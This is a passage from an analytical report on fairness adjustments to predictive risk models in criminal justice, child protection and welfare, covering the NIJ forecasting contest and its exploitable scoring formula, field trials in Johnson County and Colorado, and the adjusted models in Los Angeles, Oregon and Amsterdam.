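A list with high precision and equal recall can still do little good. Outreach workers may not be able to find the people on it, or the help may work better for one group than for another. Lamba and colleagues give the examples of programmes offered only in English and after-school tutoring for pupils who have jobs. Researchers can use past records to check who returned to jail, but they cannot tell from those records who would have stayed out with help.

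In the county example, suppose outreach prevents half of the returns among listed people in group A but only a quarter in group B, perhaps because few staff speak the language that most of B's members speak. The original list contains 46 people from A and 30 from B who would return, so the programme prevents about 30 returns. The adjusted list contains 38 such people from each group, so the programme prevents about 28. Precision is 76% on both lists and recall is now equal, yet the programme prevents fewer returns overall and still prevents twice as many in A as in B. The county would do better to hire staff who speak the language than to move more places from A to B.

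Staff can also undo an adjustment, because in most programmes a caseworker or judge sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision. If caseworkers skip people they consider hard to reach, and more of those people are in group B, recall will be unequal among the people who actually get help. Tests on past records don't measure this effect because they assume that staff follow the list exactly.

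Selective labels also limit these tests. San Jose can find violations only in buildings its inspectors visit, and they do not visit every building each year. If inspectors visited poorer neighbourhoods less often, or looked mainly at the worst buildings there, the measured recall for those neighbourhoods could be wrong both before and after the adjustment.

Finally, a successful programme changes the data used to train later models. If outreach keeps people out of jail, the county's next records will show fewer returns among the people it selected, and a model trained on those records may wrongly rate similar people as low risk. The county would then give fewer places to the group it had helped most. To avoid this, it has to record who received help and compare them with similar people who did not. That comparison requires a trial with new cases, such as the one Johnson County began after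 these tests.

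## A forecasting contest and field trials

Researchers who test a model on past records already have the outcomes, and may keep adjusting the model until the results look good. A forecasting contest prevents this because the organiser withholds the outcomes until entrants have sent in their predictions. In a randomised trial, staff use the model on new cases, so the trial can also measure whether anyone is better off.

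### A contest with a prize for fairness

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Department of Justice, offered prizes for predicting which people on parole in Georgia would be arrested again. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) describes the data and results. The records covered more than 25,000 people who left prison on parole between 2013 and 2015, all recorded as Black or white. Entrants got full records for about 18,000 of them and had to predict whether each of the other 7,807 would be arrested for any new felony or misdemeanour. The contest had a separate round for each of the first three years after release, and before the second and third rounds NIJ removed the people who had already been rearrested.

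NIJ divided the records at random, so the training and test data cover the same years. The contest therefore tested whether a model predicts well for other people in the same years, which is easier than predicting for a later period.

NIJ measured accuracy by the Brier score, another name for the mean squared error of the forecasts. A forecast of 0.7 for someone who is then arrested adds an error of 0.3² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and an entrant who gave everyone a 50% chance would score 0.25. For the fairness prizes, NIJ treated each forecast of 0.5 or more as a prediction of rearrest, worked out the false positive rate (FPR) for each race, and calculated

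$$\text{fairness score}=(1-\text{Brier score})\times\big(1-|\text{FPR}_{\text{Black}}-\text{FPR}_{\text{white}}|\big).$$

A perfect entry would score 1. NIJ focused on false positives because a person wrongly labelled high-risk may get excessive supervision, which earlier research had linked to worse outcomes.

| | Brier score from averages by age, sex and race | Best Brier score in the contest | Average racial gap in FPR, all entries with a gap | Average racial gap in FPR, fairness winners with a gap |
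|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, year 1 | 0.190 | 0.172 | 1.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Women, year 2 | 0.145 | 0.120 | 2.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Women, year 3 | 0.128 | 0.114 | 2.5 points | No winner had a gap |
| Men, year 1 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 1.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Men, year 2 | 0.186 | 0.154 | 1.6 points | 0.3 points |
| Men, year 3 | 0.162 | 0.146 | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |

The first column shows the lowest error from using the average rearrest rate of people with similar demographics as each person's prediction. The best entries had errors 10 to 18% lower than that. The winners of the fairness prizes had almost no racial gap, but a flaw in the scoring formula makes this weaker evidence than it seems that a model can be both accurate and fair.

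### Winning by flagging nobody

Only about 30% of the people on parole were rearrested in the first year, so few forecasts reached 0.5. Mohler and Porter (2021) point out in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score* that an entrant could lower those forecasts to 0.4999. The model would then predict no rearrests, so both false positive rates, and the gap between them, would be zero, while the Brier score would barely change.

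In a hypothetical group of 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people on parole, 300 people of each race are rearrested. A model gives 100 of the Black people and 60 of the white people a 0.6 probability of rearrest, and exactly 60% of them are rearrested. Everyone else has a forecast below 0.5.

| | Original forecasts | Forecasts capped at 0.4999 |
|---|---|---|
| Black people flagged | 100 | 0 |
| White people flagged | 60 | 0 |
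| False positive rate, Black people | 40 of 700 (5.7%) | 0% |
| False positive rate, white people | 24 of 700 (3.4%) | 0% |
| Recall, both groups together | 96 of 600 (16%) | 0% |
| Brier score | 0.190 | 0.191 |
| Fairness score | 0.791 | 0.809 |

For someone with a 60% risk, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24, and a forecast of 0.5 has one of 0.25. The cap therefore adds 0.01 to the expected error for each of 160 people, which raises the average over all 2,000 by 0.0008. In exchange, the entrant gains about 0.018 on the fairness score, but the model no longer identifies anyone for extra supervision or support.

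The real data gave much the same result. Mohler and Porter trained 11 models on half of the 18,000 full records and tested them on the rest. Ordinary linear regression wrongly flagged 4.8% of Black people and 3.0% of white people, and scored 0.793 for fairness. Capping its forecasts raised the score to 0.808, the highest of any model. A method that penalised the racial gap during training reached 0.794. The gain from capping was about seven times the gap in Brier score between the best large-business entry and the fourth-placed small-business entry in the first round.

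Mohler and Porter also entered the contest. They came first, third and second in the three rounds for women, where they capped their forecasts, but never finished in the top five for men, where they did not. A tiny gap in the contest results is therefore no evidence that a model is useful, because an entry that flagged nobody would have had no gap.

A lower threshold would not have fixed the formula. With a threshold of 0.3, close to the actual rearrest rate, the ordinary regression scored 0.702 and a capped version scored 0.798. Better rules would also reward recall or require every entrant to flag the same number of people. An agency that uses top-k selection already has this protection because it must fill a fixed number of places.

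The results at the 0.3 threshold are more useful to a parole agency because the models flag many people at that level. The regression's false positive rate was 48.5% for Black people and 35.4% for white people. Mohler and Porter then lowered the scores of Black people above the threshold, which has the same effect as raising the threshold for that group. Their false positive rate fell to 36.9%, and the published scores imply that the Brier score rose by only about 0.001.

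That figure understates what the agency might lose. Lowering a person's forecast from 0.32 to 0.2999 hardly changes the Brier score, but it reverses the decision about them. The agency would need to know how many of the people no longer flagged were later rearrested.

The same caution applies to a winning team's account of its own adjustment. In *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge*, Wheeler (2021) says that the team deliberately biased its predictions to compete for the fairness prizes and still won an accuracy prize in the second round. In a later post, *Variance of leaderboard metrics for competitions*, Wheeler estimates that the adjustment worsened the team's first-round Brier scores by 0.001 to 0.002. That was enough to affect the contest rankings, which often depended on the fourth decimal place, but it gives little indication of how the lost accuracy would affect a parole office.

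Georgia was also a fairly easy case because rearrest rates were similar for the two groups. In the full records, 31.0% of Black people and 28.2% of white people were rearrested in the first year. By Chouldechova's equation, a model with equal precision and recall for both groups would have a false positive rate only 1.14 times as high for Black people. At the contest's threshold, the regression's false positive rate was 1.6 times as high for Black people, so the difference in base rates explains only a small part of the gap. In Broward County, the base rates alone would produce a ratio of 1.6.

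The National Institute of Justice later published a synthesis of the winners' reports, which acknowledges that the contest used narrow definitions of fairness and accuracy.

### Mental-health outreach in Johnson County

The Johnson County model had worked well on past records, where equalising recall hardly affected its precision. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the county used the model on new cases. The trial enrolled people between May 2019 and January 2020 and followed each for a year.

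The county's crisis team could contact 100 extra people a month, and about 8,000 residents were eligible at any time. The researchers randomly assigned each person once to the outreach group or the control group. People in the control group could still get help in the usual ways.

The model predicts who will return to jail, but these are not necessarily the people whom outreach helps most. The researchers initially suspected that people at the highest risk might need more than a phone call and a visit could offer. They therefore divided the 100 places among three tiers of risk:

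- **High risk:** 40 places for people in the top fifth of scores. The researchers drew them at random from the 50 highest-scoring people in the outreach group.
- **Medium risk:** 40 places for people chosen at random from the middle fifth.
- **Low risk:** 20 places for people chosen at random from the bottom two-fifths.

They chose people from the control group in the same way for comparison. The crisis team did not know anyone's tier or rank.

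The model's ranking remained predictive in the trial. In the high-risk tier, 51% of the control group returned to jail within a year, far more than in the other tiers. In the last test period on past records, however, 82 of the 100 highest-scoring people had returned. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the trial drew on a narrower population and moved down the ranking to lower-scoring people as others reached the limit of two monthly lists. The pandemic also cut jail bookings by about 40%. Even so, an agency should not assume that a model's precision on past records will carry over to the programme it runs.

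Outreach had its largest and most consistent effects in the high-risk tier. The ranges below follow from the published standard errors.

| Outcome within a year, high-risk tier | Control group | Estimated effect of outreach | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the county's mental-health services | 16% | +10.8 points | +4 to +18 |
| Entered a county mental-health programme | 10% | +4.5 points | −1 to +10 |
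| Had an ambulance call | 17% | −2.9 points | −9 to +3 |
| Arrested in the county's two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | −13 to +1 |
| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points | −13 to +5 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | −25 to +2 |

These estimates compare everyone selected for outreach, including people the crisis team never reached, with the control group. There is good evidence that outreach led more people to use mental-health services. The effects on arrests and jail are promising, but uncertain enough that outreach may have had no effect on either.

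The number of participants is unclear. The text reports 3,221 people, 1,009 of them in the high-risk tier, but the groups in the sample table add up to 1,523, with 508 in that tier. The results above almost certainly come from the smaller sample, because nine monthly lists of 100 people, with control lists of the same size, could include at most 1,800 people. The standard error for jail bookings, 4.5 points, also fits a group of 508; with 1,009 people, it would be about 3.1.

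The trial used the model's original ranking throughout and did not compare it with a list adjusted for race. Its results on the effects of outreach are also not broken down by race. Since the trial could not establish an effect on bookings even for the whole high-risk tier, it would have had little chance of detecting a difference between racial groups.

It does suggest where adjusting for racial equity would reduce accuracy more. The researchers plotted the model's recall against its false positive rate for each racial group at every threshold. Near the top of the ranking, the curves for Black, white and Hispanic people were similar. In the middle and lower ranges, the model was clearly worse for Black people, so reaching the same recall for them would require a higher false positive rate.

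The curves are close together in the high-risk tier, so a programme that takes only the highest scorers can probably equalise recall with little loss of precision, as in the tests on past records. A larger programme might lose more. The county's outreach also seemed to work best in the high-risk tier.

Two groups can have similar curves and still have different recall, because one threshold for everyone can fall at different points on their curves. On past records, the county's original list had higher recall for white people.

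### Risk scores in child protection

Staff in the Johnson County trial contacted the people on a list, whereas social workers in child protection see a score and then make their own decision. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of such a score in a large, unnamed Colorado county. Douglas County, a different Colorado county, had introduced a similar tool as a year-long randomised trial in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*.

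The county's hotline receives reports of suspected abuse and neglect. Teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate, and they choose about 30%. An investigation can protect a child, but it can also be intrusive and frightening for the family, so the decision is both assistive and punitive.

The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the child will enter foster care within two years. It relies mainly on the household's past contact with child protection. It does not use race, ethnicity or the new allegation, which the team reads for itself. Foster care is a questionable outcome to predict, because it depends on earlier officials' decisions as well as on danger to the child. In the control group, though, children with higher scores also had more hospital visits of kinds associated with maltreatment.

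The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills randomised households, and each household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Teams could see scores only for households in the treatment group, and they were free to ignore the scores. They wrote the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

### Effects on children's safety

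Grimon and Mills measured harm from statewide hospital records instead of treating child protection's own decisions as evidence of maltreatment. They combined six kinds of visit, such as injuries and drug exposure, into one index. Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams could see the score (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from an average of 0.17 per child, although that result was less certain (p = 0.068). They had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the way of combining them. A simple count gave a slightly weaker result (p = 0.10), so the evidence for a benefit is moderate.

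Teams in the treatment group seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or high-scoring children more often. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, which suggests that its teams were leaving out safer children. They found injuries in about 11% of the children they investigated, compared with 6% in the control group. Their notes also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often. One explanation is that the score summarised the family's history and left more time to discuss the new allegation.

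### Effects on racial disparities

The tool reduced racial disparity most in investigations of children with below-median scores. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children in this range than other children. With the tool, the rates were similar, and harm to the Black children did not detectably increase.

This result rests on very few children. Only 170 in the trial were Black, and the smallest group in the comparison had 23. With 23 children, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points, and more if some of them are siblings, because teams make one decision for the whole household. A gap of 60 points is too large to dismiss as chance, but its exact size and how much of it the tool removed are uncertain. Across all scores, the tool lowered the investigation rate for Black children by an estimated 13 points, which is also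 imprecise.

The evidence on disparities in harm is weaker. In the control group, harm was higher among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls. The estimates suggest that the tool reduced these gaps by 50 to 80%, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in how they used their statistical software. They still write in the abstract that hospitalisations fell especially among disadvantaged groups, a stronger claim than the corrected estimates support.

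Grimon and Mills also calculated what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. This rule would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the social workers chose on their own. When social workers used the score as one piece of information, the estimated gaps were smaller than under the automatic rule for every group, though some of these differences were imprecise. An agency that measures disparities only in a model's scores could therefore overestimate or underestimate the disparities in its decisions.

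### Testing the adjustment itself

The Johnson County trial compared outreach with no extra outreach, and the Colorado trial compared decisions made with and without a score. Neither randomised a fairness adjustment, so neither can show whether people would be better off with an adjusted list than with an unadjusted one.

Such a trial would have to be very large. If outreach reduces jail bookings by 3.7 points, a trial would need about 2,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Comparing two lists is even harder, because most of the names are the same. In the invented county, equalising recall replaced 12 of the 100 people on the list. With a 3.7-point reduction, outreach to 12 people prevents about 0.4 returns to jail, so the two lists would differ by less than one return per 100 places even if outreach did nothing for the 12 replacements.

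A more practical design would fill the last places on the list by lottery among people close to the cut-off, then compare the winners and losers within each racial group. This would measure how much each group gains from the places that an adjustment would move. Collecting enough cases would still take several years, or several counties running the same programme.

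## What agencies that adjusted their models reported

Neither field trial tested a fairness adjustment, so most of the evidence on the effects of these adjustments comes from the agencies that made them. The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, Oregon's Department of Human Services and the city of Amsterdam each chose a measure of equity and adjusted a model to do better on that measure. Oregon and Amsterdam also used their adjusted models on real cases, but both had stopped using them by the end of 2023.

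### Los Angeles: four options for officials

The unit that wanted the 150 social-service plans had two goals for its model. It wanted to spend staff time on people likely to return and to improve outcomes in communities the justice system had served badly. Rodolfa and colleagues proposed recall as the measure for the second goal and discussed it with the office's policy staff over several meetings.

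The most accurate list had similar recall for Black and white people but under-represented Hispanic people. The researchers gave officials four alternatives, which combined either equal or proportional recall with either the original number of plans or a larger number.

| Option | Places | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 150 | 72.7% | Unequal |
| Equal recall, same size | 150 | 70.7% | Equal across groups |
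| Proportional recall, same size | 150 | 70.7% | In proportion to each group's return rate |
| Equal recall, larger programme | 218 | Not reported | As close as possible to 0.81% in every group |
| Proportional recall, larger programme | 228 | Not reported | White 0.66%, Hispanic 0.80%, Black 1.04% |

The recall targets in the last row imply that Black people returned at about 1.6 times the rate of white people, and Hispanic people at about 1.2 times. Rodolfa and colleagues hoped that proportional recall would eventually make these rates equal, but this programme is too small to do that. Even if every plan worked perfectly, the larger programme would prevent only about 1% of Black people's returns and 0.7% of white people's, and the ratio of their return rates would fall from 1.58 to about 1.57. The choice between equal and proportional recall would matter much more in a programme that reached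 a third of the people who return.

When the paper appeared in January 2020, the office was setting up the system on its own computers and considering whether to use the predictions in its daily work. The paper does not report which option officials chose. Its test on new cases used the original ranking, so the researchers measured the two-point loss in precision on a period whose outcomes they already knew.

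### Oregon: equal error rates for child abuse reports

Hotline staff at Oregon's Department of Human Services decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2018 they received 85,974 reports and investigated 51% of them. In 2012 they received fewer reports and investigated 43%. Staff were not very good at picking out the dangerous cases. Officials removed a child from home within two years of 13% of the reports staff investigated and 8% of those they did not.

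In November 2019 Oregon DHS described its Safety at Screening Tool, which was meant to improve these decisions and was adapted from a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. It estimates how likely officials are to remove the child within two years if staff investigate, and how likely the child is to be involved in a later investigation if they do not. Staff see each estimate as a score from 1 to 4, with 3 and 4 meaning above-average risk. They see the scores only after entering the details of the report, and they make the decision themselves.

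The model's inputs include race and ethnicity. The department thought that leaving them out would do little to prevent bias.

The department's research office chose error-rate balance as its measure of fairness after consulting academics. It wanted a measure that counted both false positives and false negatives, which makes sense for a decision that is both assistive and punitive.

The department summarises the balance in one number, an index that compares error rates across four groups. For each of the six pairs of groups, it divides the smaller false negative rate by the larger, then does the same for false positive rates. The index is the lowest of the twelve resulting ratios. An index of 1 means that all groups have the same error rates, while 0.5 means that, for one kind of error, some group has half the rate of another.

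Before correction, the index was 0.43, because the false positive rate was 15% for Black children and 34% for Native American children. The department then set a separate threshold for each group, looking for thresholds that balanced the error rates, kept the predictions accurate and stayed close to the original cut-offs. The index rose to 0.76, while the accuracy of the model that predicts removal fell from 81% to 79%.

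| Group | False negative rate, before | False negative rate, after | False positive rate, before | False positive rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 36% | 29% | 15% | 21% |
| Hispanic | 29% | 27% | 19% | 21% |
| Native American | 24% | 30% | 34% | 27% |
| White (apparently with Asian) | 34% | 30% | 16% | 20% |
| All children | 33% | 29% | 17% | 21% |

A score of 3 or 4 seems to count as a prediction of removal in the rates, since the department's results for each score give the same totals.

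With the correction, the tool wrongly flagged fewer Native American children but missed more of those whom officials later removed. The reverse happened for the other groups, so no group did better on both kinds of error. Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief*, a summary for a wider audience, states that the correction improves the predictions for each racial group, but the table does not support that claim.

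### What the correction meant for Black families

Black children had the lowest false positive rate before the correction. Afterwards, a Black child who would have stayed at home was 40% more likely to get a high score than before. If an investigation is mainly a burden, the correction made the tool worse for Black families to make it more equal. The rise in the index from 0.43 to 0.76 does not show this.

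If investigations mainly protect children, the correction helped Black children, because the tool missed 29% of the Black children whom officials later removed, down from 36%. But if officials removed some Black children without good reason, some of the children the original model missed should have stayed at home, and identifying more of them is not an improvement.

A department mainly worried about needless investigations could have raised the threshold only for Native American children, which would have reduced false positives for them without adding any for other children. However, after the correction, the tool still missed 30% of the Native American children whom officials removed, and lowering their false positive rate to about 16% would have raised that figure further.

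The correction also raised the share of children with a high score (3 or 4) for removal from 21% to 24%. The published results imply that precision fell from about 23% to 21%. Among the 144,166 children in the department's test, that means roughly 4,000 to 5,000 more false alarms and about 400 fewer missed cases. Balancing error rates does not require this increase in high scores. The department could have also required the total number of high scores to stay the same, which would have shown more clearly how much balancing alone reduced accuracy.

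The fall in accuracy from 81% to 79% is not very informative either. Officials removed only 7% of the children in the test, so a tool that gave every child a low score would have been 93% accurate while identifying none of the children who were removed.

### A penalty for each changed score

Two of the department's researchers used a more elaborate method for a later decision, whether a child in foster care can safely go home. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (Purdy and Glass, 2020) describes a model that predicts whether the return will fail, meaning the child goes back into care for at least 14 days within a year. About 17% of returns in Oregon failed. The department hoped to send more children home safely and to find families who would need extra support.

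A large work group chose to measure fairness by error-rate balance, which Purdy and Glass had compared with eight other definitions. The group included caseworkers, managers, lawyers, a tribal representative, foster parents, and current and former foster youth. Making error rates exactly equal can require assigning some scores at random, which the department's stakeholders would not accept, so the researchers looked for the best result possible with fixed thresholds.

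At the middle of the tool's three thresholds, the uncorrected model gave a high score to 34% of Black children whose return would have succeeded. The figure was 21% for a group that combined Hispanic, Pacific Islander and Asian children. To find better thresholds, Purdy and Glass minimised

$$(1-w)\,(1-\text{index})\;+\;w\times(\text{share of scores that change}).$$

The weight $w$ runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means the agency is more reluctant to change scores. Suppose an agency can keep its current thresholds, with an index of 0.61, change 2.5% of scores to reach 0.75, or change 5% to reach 0.82. With $w=0.5$, the three options have values of 0.195, 0.138 and 0.115. The lowest value is best, so the agency changes 5% of scores. With $w=0.8$ the 2.5% change is best, and with $w=0.9$ it is best to keep the current thresholds.

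Purdy and Glass repeated the search for 101 values of $w$. For each value they used 200 random samples with only one return per child, because many children had gone home more than once. They plotted the index against the share of changed scores to get a trade-off curve for each threshold. The curves had different shapes, but the index was still rising when 2.5% of scores had changed, and it peaked at a little under 5%. The researchers considered that a small change and chose the thresholds with the highest index.

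| Threshold | Index, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.68 and 0.83 | 46% and 45% | 62% and 64% |
| Average risk | 0.61 and 0.82 | 71% and 70% | 27% and 28% |
| High risk | 0.59 and 0.87 | 83% and 83% | 5% and 5% |

Changed scores are an imperfect measure of lost accuracy, because some changes correct wrong predictions. Purdy and Glass therefore also checked the usual performance measures, and none worsened by more than about two points. They warn that these results may be optimistic, because they did not test the thresholds on separate records. Even so, the curve is more useful to officials than the single before-and-after comparison for the screening tool, because it lets them compare intermediate options.

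This correction favoured Black families by raising the predicted risk at which Black children got a high score, whereas the hotline correction had made high scores more common among them. At the average-risk threshold, the original cut-off was a 12.8% predicted chance of failure for everyone. The new cut-offs were 14.6% for Black children, 13.5% for Native American children, 12.4% for white children and 11.0% for the combined group. The department used the same measure, error-rate balance, both times, so an agency that commits to it has to accept corrections in either direction.

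Separate thresholds also mean that the same score represents different levels of risk in different groups. A child with a 35% predicted chance of a failed return gets the highest score in the combined group but not in any of the others. Because the tool has two purposes, the higher threshold for Black families helps them when a high score would delay a child's return, but makes extra support harder for them to get when a high score is used to offer it.

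Selective labels are also a problem, because Purdy and Glass trained the model on children who had gone home, but the department planned to use it on all children who had been in care for 90 days.

### Why Oregon stopped

The department introduced the screening tool in December 2018 with 11 staff members. By July 2019, about 90% of hotline staff had completed the training and were using the tool. Over the same months, the department merged its local hotlines into one statewide service and hired about 70% of the new service's staff from outside child welfare. It expected these changes together to reduce investigations of low-risk reports and racial disparities in foster placements by the end of 2019, but acknowledged that it would be hard to isolate the effect of any one change. The 2019 documents contain tests on past records but no results on staff decisions.

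In May 2022 the department emailed staff to say that they would stop using the tool at the end of June. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, reported that the email presented the change as a way to reduce disparities in investigations. The announcement came weeks after Ho, Burke and their colleagues at the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in the Allegheny tool. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon who had questioned the department about bias, welcomed the decision as a response to those concerns and called such algorithms "untested".

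The department gives a different reason in Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use*. Its spokesman, Jake Sunderland, denied that biased results or press coverage had led to the decision. In 2021 the department chose a new screening process, Structured Decision Making, in which staff work from information about the particular family. Sunderland said a risk score derived from statewide records was incompatible with it.

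The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the department wanted the new process partly for equity and could have hoped it would reduce disparities without having found that the old tool was biased. But Sunderland would not tell Ho and Burke whether particular disparities had influenced the decision, and without figures from the tool's three and a half years of use, outsiders cannot judge for themselves. Wyden's word "untested" is unfair given the work on past records, but it reasonably describes what the public knew about the tool's effects.

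By June 2022 the department had also paused its pilot of the model for returning children home, because the data were inadequate. Sunderland did not expect the pilot to resume soon.

### Amsterdam: a bias that changed direction

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of investigations find nothing wrong. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account by journalists who obtained the model and results from its use, the city wanted Smart Check to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, find errors in a larger share of those it flagged, and treat groups fairly. The city had reason to be careful after a national scandal over child care benefits, in which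 the government used an algorithm to look for fraud and nearly 35,000 parents were falsely accused, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations. The city tested it for bias by comparing Dutch with non-Dutch nationals, and Western with non-Western nationals. These groups differ from the racial groups that US agencies record, because Black and white Dutch citizens fall into the same group and the non-Dutch group includes white Europeans.

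Amsterdam chose its own measure, the share of *all* applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and they thought a measure based on precision would reflect efficiency more than harm. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on this measure and three others.

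| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged on the city's measure, which is the share of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged. They were 1.7 times as likely on the false positive rate, which counts only applicants who did not need investigation. Precision, however, was worse for Dutch applicants. The first two gaps differ because a larger share of non-Dutch applicants did need investigation. The figures imply about 60%, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly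 flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have passed the city's test, but a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigation would have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch applicant.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. On the city's measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which agencies rarely do, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

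### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city responded by changing how much each past case counted in training. For example, if 40% of Western applicants and 60% of non-Western applicants in the old files needed investigation, each Western case that needed it could count as 1.25 cases and each non-Western one as 0.83. Cases that did not need investigation would count as 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western applicants. The weighted share needing investigation would then be 50% in both groups, which would make the model less likely to treat inputs that are common among non-Western applicants as signs of a problem.

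On the test data, this made Western and non-Western applicants almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, as expected from the theorems on conflicting measures. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants also grew. The city had tried to correct only the bias by nationality.

A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had already asked the city to stop, arguing that checking everyone this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some inputs the council had objected to, including age, and went ahead with a pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 real applications and ended in August 2023.

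In the pilot, the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city gave a more favourable account on its research website, openresearch.amsterdam, reporting that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

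The accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports points out that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Any claim that one was better depends on a comparison with earlier applicants, which is weak evidence either way.

"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's results on bias. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of applicants overall. A 22% difference would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 11% of women and 9% of men. The margin of error on that two-point gap is about three points, so the gap could be due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of applicants, the same 22% difference would be on the edge of statistical significance. The pilot therefore gives little reason to think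 that reweighting created a lasting bias against women or Dutch nationals, but it also didn't confirm that the model was fair.

More than half of the cases in the model's training data needed investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city had set the model's threshold too low, which would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to fix. A low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction. Nationality and errors may have been less closely linked among new applicants than in the old files, so that weights calculated from those files corrected too much.

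In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The team had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that the city was still choosing a biased process. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks the project was wrong from the start. He argues that no series of tests could prove the model fair, because a correction for nationality can still leave migrant women worse off, and a correction for migrant women can leave out those in certain neighbourhoods.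 That is true, but it applies equally to the caseworkers. The stronger argument for stopping is that the pilot had not shown a clear benefit to set against the risk.

### How far to trust an agency's own figures

Agencies know which measures they considered and why they rejected some of them, and an outsider could hardly reconstruct the choices Oregon's work group made. Their technical reports can also be candid. Oregon published the table showing that false alarms rose for Black children. The less technical summaries deserve more caution, as Oregon's research brief shows. In September 2025, Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still stated that Smart Check treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics, two years after the pilot had failed to confirm this.

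The people who report the results usually have a stake in them. The director of the Los Angeles unit co-wrote the paper about its model, and Purdy and Glass worked for the department whose tool they assessed. Amsterdam allowed a partial check by Lighthouse Reports. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for each group. Other agencies could copy this arrangement, but it still requires trusting the agency that runs the tests, and Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

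These agencies are also unlikely to be typical. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and the French social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Purdy and Glass found that other US child welfare agencies either ignored the fairness of their models or measured it without correcting it. Agencies with skilled analysts and a commitment to equity lost little accuracy, but an agency that buys a tool and adjusts it once may lose more.

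None of the three agencies published a comparison of how people fared with and without the adjustment. An agency could gather some of that evidence cheaply by storing both the adjusted score that staff see and the original score, which is hidden from them, for every case. In Oregon's model for returning children home, the two scores would have differed in about 5% of cases. The adjustment could change decisions only in those cases, so the agency could track what staff decided in them and what happened to the children.

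## Studies of tools in use

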